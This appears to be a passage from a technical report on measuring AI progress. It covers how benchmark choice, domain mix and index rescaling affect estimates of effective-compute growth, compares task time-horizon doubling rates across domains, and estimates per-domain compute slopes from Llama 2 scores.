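To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks at random into equal halves and measured the gap each time. The p-values ran from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, with an average of 0.22, so a random split produces a gap that large about a fifth of the time. This is not significant evidence of tuning or selective reporting, but a test with so few benchmarks can easily miss a real effect. The result also shows that, with a collection this small, changing which half is used can easily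 shift the estimate of a model's level by the equivalent of doubling its training compute.

The two sets also differ in their mix of domains. The nine reported benchmarks include the mathematics tests FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. The candidates for the unreported set include a visual physics test, a story-writing test and GeoBench, but no mathematics tests. A gap between the sets could therefore reflect what the benchmarks measure as well as who reports them.

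A constant gap would raise every model equally and leave the growth rate g unchanged, but a gap that widened over time would change it. If the gap had grown from zero to 0.12 over two years, the time slope would be 0.06 higher on the reported set than on the unreported set, and the implied growth rate would be about 1.4 times as high. Ho and colleagues give only the average gap, not its trend.

### Why random dropping preserves the domain mix

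When every benchmark is equally likely to be dropped, a domain that makes up a tenth of the collection still makes up, on average, a tenth of what remains. Four of the 38 benchmarks are purely mathematical (GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath). If each random selection drops half of the collection, one, two or three of these four remain in about 90% of selections, and mathematics then makes up between 5% and 16% of the remaining benchmarks. All four are dropped in about one selection in 20, or about one in 350 if each selection drops only ten benchmarks.

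Random selection is even less likely to remove all of a larger domain. The collection has at least ten coding and agentic benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Verified, Terminal Bench and OSWorld. A random half of the collection would exclude any given ten benchmarks about once in 5,000 selections, so a test with 100 selections would almost certainly never exclude the whole domain. In the two-domain formula, random dropping moves w slightly above or below its starting value, whereas removing a domain sets it to 0 or 1.

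The closeness of 0.54 to 0.55 is therefore not evidence that the collection is balanced. If the 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues suspect, most random selections from them do too. Similarly, discarding a random third of the answers to a telephone poll doesn't correct for the absence of people without telephones. The range of 0.43 to 0.64 shows how much the slope varies between collections drawn from the same pool, and it probably understates how much removing a whole domain would change the slope.

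### One benchmark, one domain or random weights

Removing benchmarks one at a time works well for finding estimates that depend on a single benchmark. It can miss dependence on a skill that several benchmarks measure, because the remaining ones keep that skill in the index. That dependence would show up only if all of those benchmarks were removed together. Random weights cover a much wider range of mixes, but the result then depends on how extreme the weights can be.

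In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) removed benchmarks one at a time and also weighted them randomly, using data on 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a ranking by the company Hugging Face that averages six benchmarks. They first measured how much separate information the six scores carry, on a scale from 1, where a single pattern explains all the differences between models, to 6, where six independent patterns contribute equally. The leaderboard scored 1.7. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

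Because of this overlap, removing MMLU-Pro changed the 1.7 by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30. The small change doesn't show that whatever MMLU-Pro measures has little influence on the leaderboard, because BBH still measured nearly the same thing, which the equal weights had been counting twice.

Even this removal changed the ranking. Two randomly chosen models kept their order about 97% of the time (a Kendall correlation of 0.946), and nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. But the top model fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved more than 100 places.

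Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to one. Its parameter, α, controls how unequal the weights tend to be. With six benchmarks, the average weight is always about 17%. The middle column of the table gives the typical deviation from that average, calculated from the standard formula for the distribution.

| α | Typical deviation of a weight, in percentage points | Trials in which the top model changed |
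|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 5 | 7 | 19% |
| 1 | 14 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 63% |

At α = 1, which makes every possible set of weights equally likely, 23 models reached first place. The model that leads under equal weights ranks only 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics test. The share of reweightings that change the leader rises from 12% to 63% as the weights become more uneven.

They also tried every combination of four of the six benchmarks. The combination of IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro agreed best with the full ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.943. The worst combination had a correlation of only 0.764, which means that about 12% of pairs of models changed order. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. This comparison is loose, since they measure the effect of weights by changes at the top of the ranking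 and the effect of inclusion by agreement over the whole ranking. Leaving a benchmark out is also an extreme case of weighting, since it gives that benchmark a weight of zero. Still, they are right that someone who modestly adjusts the weights without reconsidering which benchmarks to include may overlook the larger choice.

These results all concern rankings. The top model can change while the growth rate stays the same if the old and new leaders had nearly equal scores. Sha and Zhao's data therefore show that a composite can be sensitive to its weights, but they don't measure how sensitive g or k is.

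### Leaving a benchmark out in order to grade it

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains and how widely the developers of capable models report them. The last two grades require an estimate of how capable the tested models are. For each benchmark, the paper uses a leave-one-benchmark-out estimate, based on the other 157, so that the benchmark does not help determine its own grade.

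A model's capability score starts from its win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons on other benchmarks that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The score is then reduced for models with few results. For example, a model with results on 20 of the other 157 benchmarks keeps about 88% of its win rate. The capability scores determine how much each model counts in the calculation of a benchmark's remaining room and its adoption. In the final list, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, ranks first with 0.68 out of 1, and GSM8K ranks 140th with 0.22.

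This procedure keeps a benchmark from influencing its own grade, but it is not designed to measure how much removing the benchmark changes capability estimates. Its scores also could not serve as the C in a growth calculation without more work, because the win rate counts a one-point win the same as a 40-point win and so discards the distances between models, which both g and k depend on. The index can help researchers choose which benchmarks to include by identifying those that still separate good models.

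### Repeating an estimate with a different index

Running the same analysis on two indices is another way to test the choice of benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, repeated its analysis of hypotheses scored in ECI points using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was available for 55% of its 18,574 papers. Two of its main effects kept the same direction. A change of index can alter a growth rate much more easily than the direction of an effect, because a growth rate also depends on the effect's size.

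In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether growth in its own capability index, the AECI, had accelerated, and found an upward bend. The size of the bend varied significantly with the dataset and method. This is evidence that the choice of data affects the measured rate of improvement over time, though Anthropic did not convert the result into compute.

Among analyses of effective compute, MIRI's "catch-up" estimate comes closest to such a test. It puts algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of thresholds on the Intelligence Index, it fits a line through the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any before them. The resulting rates range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year among thresholds with at least two such models. The median is 16, and the unweighted mean in log compute is about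 30. Weighting each threshold by how much the author trusts it raises the mean to nearly 60, roughly doubling it without any change to the benchmark weights.

The checks on this estimate dropped or filtered models, not benchmarks. One rerun left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability. The weighted figure fell to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The index weighted ten benchmarks equally, and the author acknowledged that its agentic tasks and recent tests probably favoured newer models, since hardly anyone was training models to use tools two years earlier. If so, older models score lower on this index than they would on one made of older tests, which makes catching up look faster, but the author didn't estimate by how much.

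The secondary estimate of Ho and colleagues, which has a median of about 10, can be roughly compared with MIRI's median of 16 because its method is much closer to MIRI's than their main method is. These medians differ by a factor of 1.6, while the headline figures differ by a factor of ten. Even the smaller gap cannot be attributed to the benchmarks, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and MIRI did not, and the two analyses grouped models by capability in different ways. These differences could just as easily hide a larger effect of the index as create a false one. Within each analysis, the rates at different capability levels also differ by far more than a factor of 1.6.

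As of December 2026, no published study refits both g and k for each domain, and none repeats one compute-efficiency estimate on several indices while keeping the models and method the same. Several come close. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis index estimates separate time trends for different skills but doesn't include training compute. Epoch AI's review of algorithmic progress includes an example that compares GPT-3 with a later OpenAI model trained on a similar amount of compute. The example uses only scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, including for its compute slope, and implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. It has no matching calculation for mathematics or coding.

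To build a cybersecurity index, Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to its general collection and re-estimated all the difficulties and slopes. The general index has 41 benchmarks, so cybersecurity would make up about 45% of the combined list. Comparing g/k before and after such a refit would test the effect of the domain mix, but Epoch AI uses this refit only for the cybersecurity scores and keeps the general index separate.

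Artificial Analysis publishes the weights in its indices, which would allow a simpler experiment. Its Engineering Index, for example, gives engineering knowledge a weight of 30% and agentic coding 15%. Someone could apply the catch-up method to several of these indices, with the same models and compute estimates, and see how the rate changes. This would not require k. The need for k is the main obstacle to refitting the method of Ho and colleagues by domain, because a benchmark on which all the Llama models score close to zero can't be used to measure how much compute helps.

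## Progress over time measured domain by domain

Researchers can estimate the time slope g from dated scores alone, whereas estimating the compute slope k requires a family of models that share a recipe. This makes g much easier to measure in individual domains, and several groups have done so for mathematics, software, cybersecurity and science questions. However, they report their results in different units, and progress in a domain can look fast in one unit and slow in another.

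### Faster progress since the first reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of capability. One was the ECI, which it extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another was the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. A model with a time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. Epoch AI took the logarithm of each horizon, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line.

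Epoch AI built the other two measures from more detailed results. Its combined mathematics index uses answers to individual questions from MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and every tier of FrontierMath, with further results from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics problems. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

This is the ECI's formula with questions in place of benchmarks, where θ is the model's ability, and b and a are the question's difficulty and slope. Splitting a benchmark in two would change the ECI but not this index.

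The remaining index covers WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning tasks. On some of these tasks a model can score points by guessing, and on others even the best possible solution falls short of 100%. Epoch AI therefore converted each accuracy p into

(p − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)

and set negative values to zero. If guessing gets 20% and the ceiling is 90%, an accuracy of 55% becomes 50%.

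Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. The second was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the third was a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five allow for steadily accelerating progress: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

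A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. It also tried four ways of choosing the data points, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

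On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each measure alone, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well. The data are good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about how fast it is now or whether it is still accelerating.

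They also do not establish the cause. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began to run their models with more compute and train them with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Epoch AI uses "reasoning model" as a convenient label for this group of changes.

The ECI slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models come from a later analysis by Epoch AI, based on 13 and 10 record-setting models respectively. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. This initial jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

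From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI frontier rose by about 11 points a year on average, which matches the slope of neither line. Extending the reasoning line to mid-November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of the interval, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI had just changed how it fits the index.

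### The exception is also a programming benchmark

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests the benchmark's strict conditions may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work.

The data may also cover too short a period to reveal a change. WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The forecasting test for WeirdML starts in January 2025, several months after the first reasoning models came out, so it doesn't test whether a curve fitted only to scores from before their release can predict later ones.

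Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately targeted both domains, and a computer can often check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. This worry is reasonable, but the contrast with WeirdML can't confirm it, because WeirdML is also a programming benchmark. If anything, the contrast suggests that conditions such as tools and the number of attempts matter within a domain.

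The study also compares each measure only with its own past, so a measure whose growth rose from 1 unit a year to 2 would show the same acceleration as one whose growth rose from 10 to 20. To tell which domain is improving faster, researchers need a unit that means something similar in each.

### Task length as a common unit

Human working time is the best candidate so far for a unit of AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's method as an application of item-response theory, the statistical approach exam designers use to estimate ability and difficulty together. METR instead ties a task's difficulty to the time a person needs for it, so ability is measured in minutes or hours rather than arbitrary points.

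METR's original tasks came from software engineering and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics competitions, competitive programming and computer use. Leaving aside a correction for guessing, the chance that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t is

σ(β log₂(h/t))

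When h equals t, the chance of success is 50%. The slope β measures how strongly success depends on task length. With β at 0.6, the average in METR's own tests, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR estimated the horizon h and β where it had scores for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for the h that would produce that score. It treated Tesla's self-driving system separately because the time between failures is already a usable measure. The last column of the table gives METR's doubling times as doublings per year.

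| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months | 2–6 |
| Mock AIME, within that group | In the same range | About 3 months | About 4 |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40–100 times shorter | Similar to the group above | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months | 0.6 |

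Computer use shows why level and growth should be treated separately. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling, which is how far METR estimates computer use lags behind. If both horizons double every four months, that lag stays constant and g is the same for both. Including computer-use tasks would therefore lower a model's score on a composite index without necessarily slowing the index's rise.

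The short horizons may partly reflect models' difficulty using the interface. Inaccurate mouse clicks contributed to 75% of the failures that OSWorld's developers examined. However, horizons are also short on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure as text. METR considers its OSWorld estimate very uncertain because it had no breakdown of scores by difficulty.

### When a doubling is a small improvement

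Measuring progress in minutes can mislead, because a domain in which longer tasks are barely harder can have very short doubling times without unusually fast progress. In the formula above, each doubling of h raises a model's log-odds of success on any fixed task by β. At three doublings a year and a β of 0.6, the log-odds rise by 1.8 a year, which turns even odds into about six to one. If β were 0.3, the same improvement would count as six doublings a year.

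METR ran into this problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming questions. Its true β is well above 0.6, so when METR assumed 0.6, the horizon appeared to grow faster than it had. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, β fell as models approached the top of the scale, because the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones.

Video understanding is the extreme case. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this trend suggests that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR concluded that a time horizon means little for this domain. A question about a long video may need only a few moments of it, so a longer video adds few steps to the task.

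Many of the human times are also estimates. For the mathematics competition questions, METR worked backwards from the three-hour limit of a 15-question exam and adjusted for how many people get each question right. For the MATH benchmark, one of the authors timed himself on practice questions. METR also notes that people may choose to build benchmarks in domains where they expect quick progress, which would make overall AI progress look faster than it is.

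### Newer figures for software and cybersecurity

METR has since updated its main set of tasks to Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, on this version, the leading models' horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days), or about 2.8 times a year. For domains beyond software, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* refers readers to its follow-up comparison, so comparisons across domains still depend largely on models from 2025 or earlier.

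Cybersecurity is an exception, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains its own time-horizon series. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

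A doubling time of 4.7 months is about 2.6 doublings a year and falls within METR's interval for software. AISI's test is stricter in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimate requires 80% reliability and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon, but as long as β is constant, it shortens every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Consistent with this, AISI's earlier estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80% reliability.

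### Science questions sped up too

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides a check on whether the acceleration was confined to mathematics and programming. It mainly tests whether records of how models solve easy tasks can predict their performance on hard ones, and for that test it estimates capability scores in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity from answers to individual questions.

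Each domain has its own fit, so a one-point gain in mathematics may not be the same size as a one-point gain in science. Ratios of two gains within the same domain can be compared across domains because the unit cancels. The table covers three models with scores in both science and mathematics. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the yearly gain after DeepSeek-V3 by the yearly gain before it.

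| Domain | GPT-4, June 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | −0.91 | 0.09 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | −1.85 | −0.73 | 1.68 | 2.5 |

Progress on science questions became about twice as fast, and the difference from mathematics is small enough to be chance, given the uncertainty in each score. In both domains, the later period includes the one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. These ratios therefore overstate the change in the underlying slope, but there is no sign that the acceleration excluded science.

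That only partly weakens the case for a sharp divide between mathematics and everything else, because many of the science questions, like mathematics problems, require reasoning, and most have answers that are easy to check. The science set combines GPQA Diamond, ARC-Challenge (an older school-level test) and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, many of which test knowledge as well as reasoning.

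The paper has no coding or cybersecurity scores from before 2025, so it cannot show whether progress in those domains sped up when reasoning models arrived. Its scores do suggest that the fastest-moving domain can change from one half-year to the next. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the top coding score in the sample rose from 1.12 to 1.91 and the top cybersecurity score from 1.30 to 2.12. In mathematics, the sample's leading model of late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 1.64, and its successor, K2.6, scored 1.68, a difference well within the margin of error.

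The best closed models kept improving on FrontierMath throughout 2026, so this does not indicate a general pause in mathematics. The paper mostly uses models with publicly available weights, chosen to cover a range of ability. But a rate of progress measured over any single half-year could easily put the domains in the wrong order.

### The gap in the evidence on factual recall

None of these studies isolates factual recall, the ability to produce a fact without working anything out. GPQA Diamond is the closest substitute, but not a very close one, because its questions are designed to be hard to answer with a web search and reasoning improves scores substantially. In data from Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54% in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 76% that December. xAI's Grok 4 reached 87% in July 2025.

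General knowledge tests such as MMLU rely more on recall, but they are saturated, so their flat recent slopes are weak evidence of how much more the newest models know.

A better test would ask leading models from 2023 to 2026 the same short factual questions, without web access, and include enough obscure facts to keep the best models' scores well below 100%. Until such a test is run, the common belief that factual recall improves more slowly than mathematics or coding remains plausible but untested, at least for the period since reasoning models appeared.

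### Perception starts low and may be rising fast

The evidence on perception is better, though it covers short periods. The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) provides one useful series. Models see pictures of simple physical scenes and must predict what will happen next. Each problem has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33%. Epoch AI lists scores on VPCT, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath for the same two OpenAI models, so gains on the three benchmarks can be compared directly. The last column gives the gains in log-odds, adjusted for guessing.

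| Benchmark | GPT-4o, November 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPCT (perception) | 40% | 66% | 26 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 85% | 37 | 2.2 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 0% | About 25% | About 25 | No finite value |

Science improved most between the two models in percentage points, while perception and mathematics gained about the same amount. When the same answers are scored in log-odds, perception and science tie, and the gain in mathematics has no finite value because it starts from zero. Neither scale is obviously right, so charts of raw scores can't show which domain is improving fastest.

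The perception figure is also fragile. GPT-4o scored so close to the guessing rate that a score three points higher or lower would change the log-odds gain to 1.7 or 2.8, respectively. The slope depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days before GPT-5, scored 33%, no better than guessing.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about images, on tasks ordinary people find easy, such as counting objects or following a line through a tangle. Each question was included only if three people answered it correctly. A model gets three attempts at each question and is credited if any of them is right, but the best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of the questions. None solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

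These scores are low, but the previous OpenAI model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, did far worse, solving 10.7% of the counting questions. In semantic recognition, which includes colours, actions and relations between objects, the score rose from 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September. Both gains are a little under 1.2 in log-odds. Each is more than half the VPCT gain between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and took about a quarter of the time.

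Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the selection of questions may exaggerate the difference between them. After checking that people could solve each question, Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably. If the models used for this screening resembled GPT-5.6 Sol more than GPT-6 Astra, it would have removed more of the questions that the older model could answer. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that perception has stopped improving.

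People sometimes cite *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of slow progress in perception. The paper tested 18 models on a benchmark of 544 prompts that most people would find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual prompts than on text.

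These results describe how well models performed in 2026. They cannot show a rate of progress, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately concentrated the benchmark on weaknesses by using prompts on which at least one of five recent models had failed. A share of errors can also rise while performance improves. If models once made 100 visual errors and 100 text errors, and now make 73 and 27, vision's share of the errors has risen from 50% to 73%, although the number of visual errors has fallen by 27%.

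### Indices that rise together by construction

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering share the ECI scale, but they can't show whether one domain is progressing faster than the other. Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general fit, which forces each index to rise at the general pace.

Suppose leading models reach 50% on one mathematics test when their general ECI is 130, and 50% on a harder test when it is 150. The general fit gives the tests difficulties of about 130 and 150, regardless of how much they differ in the mathematical skill they require. When Epoch AI then uses those difficulties to score the models on mathematics alone, the models again score about 130 and 150. The same happens with coding. Because a benchmark's difficulty reflects how capable models generally were when they mastered it, the domain scores don't show whether models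 improved faster in one domain than in another.

The indices can still show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, or that a developer's models have moved from lagging to leading in a domain. The cybersecurity index has the same limitation, because its scale follows the pace of progress on the larger collection of benchmarks behind it.

Rescaling an index to fixed points creates a less obvious problem. Epoch AI scaled both the ECI and its combined mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The models came out 413 days apart, so any index scaled this way rises by 20 points over that period, or about 18 points a year, whatever it measures.

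The table gives three invented indices before and after rescaling. The final date is another 413 days after GPT-5.

| Index | Original scores on the three dates | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 130, 150, 170 |
| B | 0, 5, 10 | 130, 150, 170 |
| C | 0, 1, 3 | 130, 150, 190 |

A and B look identical after rescaling, even if B originally rose five times as fast in a unit that meant the same thing for both. The rescaled scores show only that C sped up after GPT-5, although they make it look the fastest of the three. On the original scores, C gained 2 in the last period, while B gained 5.

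The choice of fixed points can distort other slopes as well. If mathematics improved 25% more between the two fixed models than its trend would suggest, because GPT-5 was unusually good at it, each point on the rescaled index would stand for 25% more progress. Every gain outside that period would then look 20% smaller. The main error comes from comparing the slopes of two rescaled indices directly. Epoch AI's test for acceleration avoids this because it compares each index with its own past. Rescaling also does not affect exp(g/k), because the unit cancels.

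### How a faster slope could mean slower growth

Task length is the only one of these units that allows even a rough ranking across several domains. The length of task that AI can complete doubles about 4 times a year in competition mathematics, 2.8 times in software, 2.6 times in cybersecurity and 0.6 times in self-driving. The gap between mathematics and software is modest and depends on approximate human times for the competition questions. Computer use was improving about as fast as software in 2025, although the tasks AI could complete were much shorter. No comparable figure exists for factual recall or perception.

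Even if the ranking is right, the growth rate of effective compute also depends on k, the number of times the horizon doubles for each added unit of log compute. As an illustration, if software tasks implied effective-compute growth of 26 times a year, the figure from the slopes of Ho and colleagues, the horizon would have to double about 0.86 times for each unit of log compute, or about twice for every tenfold increase in compute.

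If extra compute helped equally with competition mathematics and software, the 4 doublings a year in competition mathematics would imply that effective compute grows more than 100-fold a year. If it helped 43% more with mathematics, the implied growth would be 26-fold a year, the same as for software. If it helped twice as much, the implied growth would be only about 10-fold a year, even though models are improving faster at competition mathematics than at software.

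## How much each domain gains from compute and from better training

Fast-rising scores in a domain imply only modest growth in effective compute if the domain's compute slope k is also steep. Scores and their dates alone aren't enough to estimate k, so the evidence has to come from models that share a training recipe but differ in size, or from comparisons that isolate one part of the recipe.

### Ten times the compute in Llama 2

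The Llama 2 models, one of the three families behind Ho and colleagues' overall k, are old but well suited to comparing how much each domain gains from compute. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports scores in several domains for models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the largest model took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, ten times as much as the smallest.

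The table compares those two models on MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Gains are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. On GSM8K, for example, scores of 14.6% and 56.8% convert to −1.77 and 0.27, a gain of 2.04. MMLU questions have four options, so we replace p with (p − 0.25)/0.75 to correct for guessing. The last column divides each gain by ln 10, or 2.30.

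| Benchmark | 7B model | 70B model | Gain in log-odds | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | 45.3% | 68.9% | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.1% | 87.6% | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.6% | 56.8% | 2.04 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 29.9% | 1.07 | 0.46 |

Compute improved scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) about twice as much as scores on trivia (TriviaQA), measured in log-odds. GSM8K scores would therefore have to rise about twice as fast per year to imply the same growth in effective compute. Compute helped with programming (HumanEval) only about as much as with trivia, so these data do not support using a single slope for all "reasoning" tasks.

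The effect on effective compute shows up in a comparison with GPT-4, whose scores the paper also lists. GPT-4's lead over the 70B model was 2.17 on GSM8K, 1.56 on HumanEval and 1.16 on MMLU. Dividing each lead by its k and exponentiating gives the extra compute that the Llama 2 recipe would have needed to match GPT-4: about 12 times on GSM8K, 29 times on HumanEval and 7 times on MMLU. The largest lead was in mathematics, but the largest compute multiple is in programming. (These figures extend a straight line beyond the largest Llama 2 model, and OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-4, so they are only rough.)

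Without the guessing correction, MMLU's gain is 0.98 instead of 1.34, its k looks just like TriviaQA's, and the multiple for GPT-4 rises from 7 to 12. The correction assumes that a model picks at random from all four options whenever it can't identify the correct one. That assumption fails when a model can rule out one wrong option, and the resulting error is largest for small models that score close to 25%.

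Two models are too few to estimate a slope precisely. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, and if they were a random sample, the 95% range for its gain would run from about 0.5 to 1.6. Starting from the 13B model instead of the 7B lowers all four slopes by roughly a fifth. GSM8K's slope is still about twice those of TriviaQA and HumanEval, so the ratios between domains change less than the slopes.

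The paper also lists scores for the first LLaMA family, in which the largest model used about 13 times as much compute as the smallest. These scores give a k of 0.83 for GSM8K, 0.37 for TriviaQA and 0.38 for HumanEval, all close to the Llama 2 results. For MMLU, k is 0.74, higher than for Llama 2, probably in part because the smallest model scored only ten points above guessing.

Other benchmarks from the same domains give a similar order with more spread. The gain for Llama 2 was 1.81 on MATH (competition problems), 1.14 on MBPP (another programming test) and 0.63 on NaturalQuestions (factual questions that people typed into a search engine). Scoring rules can reverse the order. If a model gets 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem and needs only one success, the gain from ten times the compute is 2.27, more than on GSM8K. The low k for programming is therefore partly due to allowing only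 one attempt.

### More parameters or more data

Because every Llama 2 model was trained on the same amount of text, the additional compute went entirely into parameters. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that this kind of scaling suits some skills better than others. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the split between parameters and data at each budget. Compared with the best split for predicting text in general, a larger model and less data worked better for knowledge questions, while a smaller model and more data worked better for code.

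Roberts and colleagues tested whether the difference came only from the training mix, which was about 58% factual text and 20% code, by changing those shares at the smallest compute budget. A larger share of relevant data moved the best split towards larger models for both skills, but knowledge still needed more parameters than code when the shares were equal. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

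If so, estimates from Llama 2 probably overstate k for trivia relative to k for programming. The size of the error is unclear because Roberts and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to correct answers, not benchmark scores, and because knowledge questions favoured larger models most strongly at compute budgets far below Llama 2's. They also found that adding code to the training mix improved results on code more than moving up to the next compute budget did. A change in training can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute in one domain and a small increase in another.

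### Does better training improve factual recall?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on this. It uses 1,400 questions about obscure facts that a model cannot work out, such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91).

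Li then tested whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). It should have risen by 1.29 points a month under the "Densing Law", an earlier finding that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. A gain of 1.29 points a month for 3.5 months implies that doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points. The measured trend is therefore equivalent to multiplying a model's size by about 1.3 each year (0.9 to 1.8), compared with 11 under the Densing Law.

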